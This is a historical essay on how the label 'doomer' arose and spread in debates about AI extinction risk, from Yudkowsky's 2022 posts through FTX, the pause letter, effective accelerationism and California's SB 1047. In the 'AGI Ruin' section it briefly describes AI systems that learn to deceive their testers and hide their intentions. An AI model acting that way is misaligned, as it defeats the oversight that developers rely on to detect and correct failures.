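Tyler later used the term to criticise the Singularity Institute. He argued that the people most likely to found an organisation to prevent doom are those who think doom most likely, and that the organisation will then receive more money if donors think so too. He concluded that such organisations were bad sources of information about the true value of p(doom). For example, if 1,000 people estimate a risk that is really 1%, their guesses range from zero to 50%, and the ten most worried start an institute, its staff may all sincerely believe that the risk is close to 50%.

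A defender of the institute replied that if it was using fear to make money, it was remarkably bad at it, and that its message invited ridicule. This is a fair answer to an accusation of greed, but it doesn't address the point about who founds such organisations. The defender accepted that point and said people should also consult other sources.

In those years Yudkowsky's own estimate was hard to determine. When Karnofsky argued in 2012 that an AI built by the institute would be more than 90% likely to cause disaster, one LessWrong reader took Yudkowsky's reply to mean that this figure was unrealistically high. The reader couldn't recall Yudkowsky having openly indicated before how likely an AI project was to "doom us".

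At least one writer on existential risk, Alexey Turchin, was using the word "doomer" by 2018. He wrote of "DA-Doomers", meaning people interested in the Doomsday argument. Under this argument, if you know only your position in a sequence, you should assume you are probably not very near the beginning. For example, if LessWrong users have mentioned a subject 44 times so far, a reasonable middle guess is that they will mention it about 44 more times. The same reasoning about human births suggests that humanity may not have an enormous future. Turchin's doomers therefore thought about extinction, but their argument was statistical and did not depend on AI.

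### "Death with Dignity"

In November 2021 Yudkowsky told an anonymous questioner that he considered "the present gameboard to look incredibly grim" and saw no way out. On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was very unlikely to solve the alignment problem in time, so people should concentrate on improving its chances a little and facing the situation honestly. At the end of the post, a questioner asks whether it is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky agrees that it is. A colleague later explained, with his approval, that this exchange and the title were the only jokes.

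Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and a project that doubles them earns one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to about 67% doubles the odds, from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% almost exactly doubles them too, so it earns the same credit. His example was a project that doubled the chance "from 0% to 0%", because both figures rounded to zero.

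This scale gives people something to achieve even if they expect to fail. But the first project adds almost 17 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds a tenth of a point, so by ordinary expected value the first is worth more than 150 times as much. Yudkowsky knew this, and said he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was nearer 50%, because effort made the most difference at those odds. He said he was now trying a little less hard.

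Much of the post warns against what people might do in despair, such as assuming that something unlikely is true because everyone is doomed otherwise. Yudkowsky argued that people who do this once tend to do it again. After three such assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being right, their plans have only a one in 125 chance of fitting the real world. He also told readers not to lie to keep up morale, and not to break their ordinary ethical rules for a desperate scheme. He answered "Don't be ridiculous" when his imaginary questioner asked whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight.

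Many readers thought it sounded like giving up anyway. In a popular reply, a user called AI_WAIFU wrote that on an emotional level the goal was "tantamount to giving up", and that the post's attitude would push people towards "ineffective doomerism". AI_WAIFU intended to make a plan and get to work. Another reader was disappointed that Yudkowsky would resort to "doomposting". These are the earliest uses of "doomer" or related words about AI found so far. They are unlikely to be the first, because by 2022 people online were calling almost any kind of pessimism "doomer", and a passing remark on Twitter is easy to miss.

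Both commenters described an attitude, and neither called Yudkowsky a doomer. Much like Mann on the climate, they complained that hopelessness would stop people from doing useful work. The reply post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* makes a similar objection without using the word. Its writer was willing to grant that humanity was very likely doomed and that the right aim was to maximise the log odds of survival, but found "dying with dignity" a demotivating and depressing way to think about it.

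Readers reacted differently. One said that the post, together with a report on an alignment method that didn't work, had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem, because they could no longer assume that experts would handle it. Another wrote that it had brought them to tears, and asked how to live with the idea. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* says that several events that April made many people sharply more pessimistic, and describes "the utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everyone you value within a decade or two. These anecdotes show that gloom can motivate some people and paralyse others, but not which reaction is more common.

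Readers also argued about how Yudkowsky looked to outsiders. One reader's brother dismissed the danger of AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an "alarmist" and found him "culty". Someone else replied that far fewer people would have taken the problem seriously without Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's colleague pointed out in the same discussion that most people working full-time on alignment had a far lower p(doom) than Yudkowsky did. One reader who disagreed with Yudkowsky put the chance of success at about 30%, which most people would still find alarming.

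### The list of lethalities

The April post assumed that humanity's position was nearly hopeless but gave little explanation. Yudkowsky gave his reasons in June in *AGI Ruin*. He called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants" and published it because he had repeatedly failed to write a better one.

His central reason is that developers will have only one chance. Engineers usually learn from failure, but if an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody will be left to learn from its first serious failure. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but a weak system may be safe only because it can't do much, and a method that controls it may not work on a stronger one. Some problems may not appear until a system is capable enough to deceive the people testing it.

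Yudkowsky didn't think careful developers could escape this by waiting. Computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. He thought somebody would have to use a powerful AI to stop them. As an example of the power needed, he described an AI that could destroy every advanced graphics chip in the world, though he said he wasn't recommending this. An AI that powerful would itself be extremely dangerous, so developers would need to have solved the alignment problem first.

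The argument depends on a fairly sharp line between failures that do little harm and failures that kill everyone. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, a badly designed system might cause a disaster that most people survive, and developers could learn from it. Yudkowsky answers that a more capable system has new options, so lessons from the last failure may not apply to the next. This is plausible for deception, since a system that has learned to hide its intentions may look just like one that has been fixed. It is less obviously true of every other problem on his list.

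He also set a lower standard for success than many readers assumed. He would gladly accept an AI that could end the danger, as long as its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%. He thought the problem was solvable in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky compared the missing knowledge to a discovery about neural networks. For decades, most networks used a function called a sigmoid to determine how strongly each artificial neuron responded, which made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers eventually adopted a much simpler rule that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and it works far better. He suspected that alignment had similarly simple solutions, but doubted that anyone would find them in time.

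### Where the AI label came from

The word "doomer" came from oil forums and 4chan, and arguments about the climate had made it familiar by the time Yudkowsky's readers used it. The early examples don't support the idea that opponents of AI safety first applied it to AI. AI_WAIFU wanted to prevent a catastrophe and was warning others with the same aim not to lose heart. The discussion took place on LessWrong, which belongs to the rationalist community, though many effective altruists read it. Yudkowsky's April post addresses effective altruists directly, and his June list also appeared on the EA Forum.

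Later, when the word was common on Twitter, Ruby argued in the LessWrong post *some reasons to not say doomer* that outsiders had applied it, often as an insult, to people who rarely called themselves that. A reader asked why Ruby hadn't posted this on Twitter instead. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, answered that people at Open Philanthropy and at Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, used the word quite often, and that they frequently meant no insult and were referring to a real set of views. Another commenter used it for a group of beliefs associated with MIRI, of which pessimism about AI was only one.

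People who worked on AI risk therefore used the label themselves, to distinguish themselves from much more pessimistic colleagues. Habryka didn't say when this habit began, so we don't know whether Open Philanthropy's staff picked the word up from Twitter or were already using it. A Berkeley researcher who called MIRI's staff doomers could easily be called one by somebody on Twitter who thought AI risk was nonsense.

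Ruby suggested "AI Pessimist" for people who think a bad outcome is likely and "AI concerned" for those who think it is possible enough to worry about. One reader objected that Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two researchers very critical of AI, are surely pessimists about it but dismiss predictions of doom. Another complained that the people called "doomers" had left themselves without another name. They used to call their field "AI safety", but Yudkowsky thought that term had come to cover too many other subjects and had campaigned to replace it with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few people adopted. The commenter admitted that "doomer" was rude and offered to stop using it once they agreed on an alternative.

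## 2022 to 2023: AI risk and the label reach the public

In the summer of 2022, most people had never heard of effective altruism or wondered whether AI might kill them. Two events that November changed this. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November after spending its customers' money, which badly damaged the movement's reputation. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT. About a million people signed up within five days, and AI risk, the movement's oddest concern, began to seem less far-fetched.

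### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, often told journalists that he had gone into finance only because of "earning to give". His fortune at one point exceeded $22 billion on paper, and he had promised to give all of it away. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that his FTX Future Fund planned to award at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion. Beckstead ran the fund and MacAskill advised it. By 1 September 2022 it had awarded $160 million, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

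The fund gave AI a smaller share than its reputation suggests. Of the $132 million it had committed by that June, about $20 million went to AI, $30 million to preventing pandemics and recovering from catastrophes, and $34 million to effective altruism itself. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, citing a New York Times count, reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried had already paid for the shares, so Anthropic kept the money, and in 2024 the managers of the bankrupt exchange sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

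That leaves about $30 million for everyone else, including $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Christiano had founded. AI safety researchers mainly lost money they had expected in later years.

*Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that the fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November. They wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably break many of its promises. Some groups that had already received their money feared they would have to return it. *Hard Numbers* (Nover) reported that during Bankman-Fried's trial the following autumn, FTX was trying to recover a $6.5 million donation to the Center for AI Safety. By then the center, a San Francisco nonprofit, had organised the best-known warning about AI and extinction.

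Effective altruists argued about how much their ideas were to blame. Moskovitz, the movement's other major donor, wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient rationalisation for it, and that "either is bad". He left out the possibility that Bankman-Fried would have behaved the same way without any philosophy. MacAskill wrote of his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred" for falling for the deception. He said anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles, and quoted passages in which he and Ord had warned against doing harm for a greater good.

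Kahn noticed that those warnings rested partly on the damage bad publicity would do to the cause. That alone is a poor reason not to commit fraud, because it applies only if the fraud is likely to be discovered. MacAskill had a better reason in his earlier distinction between a banker, whose harms are side effects, and a hit man, who harms people as a means to an end. By that test, Bankman-Fried was closer to the hit man, because he used his customers' deposits as a means to his own ends.

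The movement had also vouched for him. MacAskill had even tried to interest Musk in buying Twitter with Bankman-Fried. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," MacAskill wrote. Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, pointed out that MacAskill had earlier courted Ben Delo, another cryptocurrency founder, whom US prosecutors charged in 2020 with failing to guard against money laundering. The movement therefore had some warning about cryptocurrency donors, though not about this fraud. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023.

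Many researchers at the leading AI laboratories were effective altruists or shared the movement's view of AI. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022), published on 15 November, predicted that AI safety research might suffer if the movement fell into disrepute, because the field would have less money and attract fewer talented students. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, and the subject soon received more attention than effective altruists' money had ever brought it.

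### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree to it quickly.

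During the pause, companies and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors were to check compliance. The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks on AI-generated text and images. They encouraged companies to make existing models safer and more accurate, and did not want to stop AI research in general.

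The letter mentions propaganda, lost jobs, and machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it doesn't use the word "extinction". Someone who cared only about fake news could sign it in good conscience. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. By 5 May there were 27,565, and by August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 31,810.

Some prominent signers had close ties to effective altruism or to the groups it funded, among them Tallinn and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. Many others did not, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Open Philanthropy had funded research at the institutes of two other signers, Stuart Russell and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but neither belonged to the movement, and both had built their AI careers independently of it.

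Musk also signed, in the same month he set up his own AI company, so sceptics could reasonably suspect that he wanted time to catch up. None of the leading companies paused.

### Yudkowsky in Time

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In an article published by Time on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He would have liked to exempt AI built purely for biology, but was ready to drop this if it complicated matters. Under his plan, countries would shut down the big clusters of graphics chips, track every chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system. The limit would fall over the years as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a capable system.

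In the most notorious passage, about enforcement, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a breach of the ban. He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. His proposal to use force against countries that had never signed the treaty understandably alarmed people, though he did not propose a nuclear attack or an attack on any particular datacentre.

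Effective altruists disagreed about the article on their own forum. One reader wrote that the plan made sense for someone who thought doom was more than 99% likely, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it under 20%, as the reader and most experts did. A ban that removed a 99% chance of extinction would be worth even a 10% chance of a nuclear war, which many people would probably survive, but the same risk of war would be very hard to justify if the ban removed only a 5% chance of extinction.

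Yudkowsky's defenders replied that countries would treat a state that bred plague bacteria similarly, and that they would try diplomacy and sanctions before bombing. One reader pointed out that Israel had destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The Israeli strikes therefore give some support to enforcing a ban against a small state, provided the great powers have already agreed to it, but no reason to think that a strike on China would avoid war.

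Readers also worried about how outsiders would see the article. One was afraid that it would drastically change newcomers' opinion of effective altruism, but others pointed out that it never mentions the movement. One forum user showed it to four friends who didn't work on AI. One found it hard to see why AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured slowing down drastically because experts took the idea seriously. Another agreed that safeguards made sense but found the article overwrought. Within days, a reporter had asked about the article at a White House press briefing.

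### The statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a pause, a treaty or a law. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested keeping it to one sentence, because people who disagree about policy can still agree that a danger exists.

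The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signing did not require their companies to change anything. More than 100 professors of AI also signed. Singer, Moskovitz and Tallinn represented effective altruism and its donors, but the list also included Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart.

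Hinton was the most important signer from outside the movement. He had not signed the pause letter, and he had announced his departure from Google at the beginning of May. He had worked on neural networks for decades and became alarmed by what they could do, so his fear can't be attributed to a charity's grants or the ideas on a forum. Effective altruists did help fund the organisation that collected the names, which made the statement easier to organise. FTX had given the organisation $6.5 million, and Open Philanthropy also funded it.

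Critics suspected the companies of advertising, since people who believe a product might end the world will also believe it is very powerful, and regulators may listen to its makers rather than to smaller rivals. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, complained that some of the people warning about AI had put billions of dollars into building it. This is a good reason to be careful with Altman's signature, but a poor one to dismiss Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google, or the many professors who had no AI company to promote. Another common complaint was that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the center, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

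### How the label spread

Kahn's two articles of November 2022 discuss at some length people who fear extinction from AI, but neither article contains the word "doomer". He wrote of "A.I. Safety" researchers and contrasted them with "A.I. Ethics" researchers, who study harms such as racist software and wrongful arrests. Six months later, headline writers could expect readers to understand "doomer" with little explanation.

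An early use of the label came from Scott Alexander, a newsletter author sympathetic to AI safety advocates. In an episode that the SSC Podcast (2023) dated 25 March, he listed several people's estimates of the danger, including Yudkowsky's, which he took to be above 90%. He apologised that he couldn't think of "other doomers" who were famous and had given a number. His own estimate was about 33%, and he wrote, "It's very plausible that we die, but more likely that we survive". Alexander used the word as shorthand for people more pessimistic than he was, much as researchers in Berkeley did.

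On 14 April Techdirt published Nirit Weiss-Blatt's article "The AI Doomers' Playbook", which accused AI safety advocates of spreading panic through the mass media. On 2 June, three days after the statement on extinction, the Atlantic published Matteo Wong's article "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". The word had changed in meaning as well as tone. Alexander had meant people who thought they would probably die, but the Atlantic applied the word to a warning whose signers included the heads of three companies that were building AI.

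### The argument over the word on LessWrong

Ruby's LessWrong post against the word "Doomer", from that summer, deals mainly with how a label affects the people it describes. Ruby borrowed the argument from the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who thinks that discussions of politics and religion go badly because people treat their opinions as part of who they are. In Ruby's view, a p(doom) ought to be a conclusion from evidence, which a person can easily revise. Once that person and their friends are all "Doomers", changing their mind seems disloyal. Ruby admitted being surprised when people gave unexpected numbers, and regretted that this had put pressure on them.

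Ruby had assumed that a doomer was somebody with a p(doom) above about 80%, but people at a party used the word in at least three ways. Some agreed with Ruby. Others meant anyone who thought AI was a serious danger, even with a p(doom) as low as 5%. Still others meant a particular group of researchers that included Yudkowsky, Soares and Hubinger. Alexander was a doomer only by the broadest of these definitions.

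Several readers thought Ruby had blamed the wrong thing. One said that social media made people tribal and that avoiding a word would make no difference. Another predicted that critics would answer "you started it", because AI safety advocates had called them "AI Risk Deniers". A third thought people used the word to reduce an argument to something they could ignore, and recommended not taking seriously anyone who used it. Ruby was more forgiving, because some people only wanted a short description. Ruby also distinguished "doomer" from names like "effective altruist", which people had chosen for themselves and which describe a broad outlook rather than a single forecast.

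The sharpest reply came from the reader who complained that the group had given up its other names. This reader argued that people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, so others were bound to discuss it and needed a name for it, which the group, not its critics, was responsible for finding.

This is a fair complaint about Yudkowsky, who had disowned the term "AI safety" without offering a replacement that caught on. But most people in the field had not disowned it, so critics still had a polite and accurate name for them. One reader suggested "MIRI-style pessimist" for Yudkowsky's group, and Ruby liked it. That term is accurate enough, but it is longer than "doomer" and means little to anyone who has never heard of MIRI.

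### Effective accelerationism

On Twitter, many of the people who used "doomer" as an insult called themselves effective accelerationists, or "e/acc". They took the name from effective altruism but argued for building AI as fast as possible. The earliest known mention of e/acc is in a newsletter that four pseudonymous Twitter users published in May 2022, the month after Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that the best known of them, "Based Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

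Verdon and his friends based their case on physics. The universe tends towards greater entropy, or disorder, and living things speed this up by using energy. They concluded that civilisation ought to grow, spread through space and use as much energy as it can, and that advanced AI is the quickest way to get there. This doesn't follow, because a forest fire also increases entropy, and the universe's tendency towards entropy doesn't make that good.

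Effective accelerationists also generally thought the risk of extinction was negligible, and that if it wasn't, a free market would handle it better than a government. They argued that many AI systems, owned by different people, would compete and keep one another in check. This would guard against one company or dictator controlling the only powerful AI, a danger that worries longtermists too. But if the systems were all far more capable than people, they might keep one another in check and still leave people with little.

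Their other favourite insult was "decel", short for "decelerationist". It describes what a person wants done, whereas "doomer" describes what they expect to happen. A union leader who wants to slow AI down to protect jobs could be a decel with a p(doom) of zero, while Dario Amodei, whose estimate was 25%, runs a company that builds AI. Effective accelerationists tended to use the two words for the same people. They also treated their opponents as enemies of technology in general, but AISafety.info points out that many people called AI doomers are optimistic about progress and make an exception for AI.

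The movement had been a joke among programmers, but by the summer of 2023 well-known investors such as Garry Tan and Marc Andreessen had put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. On 16 October Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he looked forward to 50 billion people living on Earth and other planets. He listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies. He argued that slowing AI down would allow many deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

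Bostrom had made half of this argument 20 years earlier in "Astronomical Waste", but concluded that extinction would be far worse than delay. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI would abolish death on the day it arrived, a six-month pause would mean about 30 million more deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

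Someone who shares LeCun's view that the total risk is below 0.01% should therefore agree with Andreessen, but someone who puts it at 10% should favour a pause if it would remove even a twentieth of that risk. A six-month pause may not have achieved this, and Yudkowsky thought it was far too short.

### "TESCREAL"

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, thought this quarrel hid how much the two sides had in common. They grouped both under the name "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists are older groups of technological utopians, and singularitarians look forward to the singularity. Torres considered effective accelerationism an extension of the same group of ideologies.

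In this account, people in both camps expect advanced AI to bring either utopia or ruin, and hope for a vast future civilisation in space. They differ mainly in how dangerous they think getting there will be. Gebru and Torres traced these hopes to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters also wanted to improve the human species. They argued that both camps draw money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as badly paid data labellers and people treated unfairly by biased software. They would rather engineers build systems for specific tasks, which others can test, than attempt a machine that can do everything.

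Gebru had a particular reason to be annoyed by the pause letter, because its first footnote cites a paper she had written with Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. She and her co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds, when the harm came from what companies were already doing.

The history gives Gebru and Torres some support. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to hasten superintelligence and only later came to fear it, and Bostrom was a transhumanist before he advised any charity. Verdon's talk of filling the universe with life would fit in one of Bostrom's essays. Both sides also treated AI as the most important technology in history at a time when many experts thought this was hype.

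James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the acronym combined philosophies with incompatible beliefs into something like a conspiracy theory. A member of Giving What We Can who buys bed nets may never have heard of cosmism. More importantly, Yudkowsky wanted to shut down the datacentres, while Andreessen wanted to build more of them. Gebru and Torres treat this difference as a detail, but it is the main question for anybody deciding what to do about AI. Whether a machine is likely to escape its makers' control also doesn't depend on what the people who first worried about it believed about eugenics.

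The grouping also leaves out people like Hinton, who fear AI but don't hold the philosophy. The complaint about neglected harms doesn't depend on the acronym and is stronger without it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported the next day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over temporarily. The board's only explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

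Commentators offered effective altruism as the missing explanation for Altman's removal. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and the Wall Street Journal connected the crisis to the movement's beliefs about AI. By this account, people who feared AI had tried to stop a company that was building it too quickly. The story delighted effective accelerationists because it gave them real directors to call "decels".

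It was a plausible guess, because OpenAI's charter required the directors to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board. It seemed to many people in Silicon Valley that effective altruists had nearly destroyed a company worth tens of billions of dollars, a year after one of their donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, had destroyed FTX.

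Evidence against this version appeared almost at once. Emmett Shear, whom the board chose to replace Murati, wrote on 20 November that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a law firm that had investigated the dismissal. The firm attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

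Much more came out under oath, after Musk sued Altman and OpenAI for abandoning the company's charitable purpose. The *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025) concerns a 52-page memo that Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, sent to the board's independent members before the dismissal. At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to Fortune (2026). After the dismissal, he signed the letter asking for Altman's return because he feared the company would collapse. Toner testified that the dismissal had "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

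Toner had an obvious reason to favor this account, since the alternative made her look like a fanatic. But complaints also came from Sutskever and Murati, neither of whom was known as an effective altruist. Harrison Dupré reports that Murati said Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

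Murati's example also shows why honesty and safety are hard to separate here. Directors who worried about AI had more reason than most to object if Altman misled people about safety reviews, and Toner's background may well have made her less willing to overlook it. But that is very different from firing him to stop AI, and it doesn't explain why his chief scientist wrote 52 pages of complaints about him.

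## 2024 to August 2026: the label becomes a political weapon

In 2023 the debate about "doomers" was mostly about open letters. In early 2024 it turned to legislation, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The bill covered any developer that did business in California, where most of the leading AI companies were based, so it would have affected the industry far beyond the state.

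### What SB 1047 required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining such a model. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model from theft, make sure it could switch the model off, and write a safety plan that included tests for "critical harm".

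Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that ordinary people could find elsewhere did not count.

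The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them, and from 2026 to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to assess, among other things, whether a customer meant to train a model the bill covered.

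The bill's list of critical harms doesn't include extinction, although people who worry about extinction plainly influenced the clause about models acting with little oversight. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's co-sponsors, told KQED that nobody had to find "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible to support the bill, because hackers or hostile states could use AI to attack infrastructure or design biological weapons.

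The bill did have ties to effective altruism. Calvin worked for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction and received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn had given money to some of the other groups that supported the bill. When somebody posted a list of such groups, Garry Tan, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). But the co-sponsors also included Encode Justice, a youth movement, and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill too.

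### How opponents used "doomer"

Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, argued that Wiener had listened to the wrong people. He wrote that when ChatGPT appeared, almost all the groups working on AI policy "were led by doomers" and funded mostly with effective altruist money, and that legislators turned to them because nobody else had shown up. He contrasted California with the US Senate, which invited more than 150 people with many different views to a series of meetings. A group of senators then published a report that largely advised against rushing into strict rules.

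Ball also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that might have sold compliance services if the bill passed. After the news site Pirate Wires reported on it, Hendrycks said he would give up his stake. Legislators had good reason to want to know about this conflict of interest, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction from AI.

From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* used the word more crudely, blaming the bill on "unscientific Doomer billionaires" and calling its co-sponsor the "Doomer-backed Center for AI Safety". Its claims about who paid for the bill were clearer than its account of what developers would have to do.

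The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned on a website it set up, stopsb1047.com, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* also describes a letter, organised by Y Combinator, in which start-ups claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". An early version did require developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they had complied, but failing to predict what a customer will do is not perjury, which requires lying under oath. Even From the New World acknowledged that amendments in August had improved the bill on criminal liability.

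Each side thought the public agreed with it. Supporters cited polls, while Martin Casado, who led Andreessen Horowitz's AI investments, wrote of a "massive public outcry" against the bill, according to Semafor. Scott Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, accused opponents of commissioning a poll that practically told people the bill was horrible before asking whether they liked it. The state Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Ball's claim that almost everyone outside effective altruism opposed it.

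The best objection to SB 1047 was about open models, not doomers. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and modify them. The bill wouldn't have required developers to shut down copies they no longer controlled. But it would have required them to take reasonable care over what other people's modifications might make a model do, which is much harder for a company that can't take its model back. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, liked the aim of making developers more accountable, but told Goldman that the bill overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers.

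A person could also take the risk of extinction seriously and still oppose the bill. In June 2024, before the final amendments, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the regulation it proposed premature. He put the danger at 25%, higher than the p(doom) of many people whom opponents were calling doomers.

California's governor rejected the bill on 29 September in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), complaining that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever people used them for, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Because the bill set a minimum cost of $100 million, it could have covered a $110 million model that wrote advertisements but not a $90 million model that could design pathogens. A state agency could have changed the threshold for computing power from 2027, but the minimum cost would have changed only with inflation.

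The bill's opponents had won, but Newsom did not adopt their view of its supporters. He disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### From Paris to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety testing on his first day. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris, the successor to Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). He said power plants and chip factories would win it.

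In his speech, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a break with the "pessimistic and foreboding" tone of earlier summits.

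David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, turned that suspicion into a fuller theory. In August 2025 he argued in a widely discussed post that people were still in control of AI. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described the post as his contribution to the debate about doomers. In November he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase echoes "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the alliance between the armed forces and the companies that sell them weapons.

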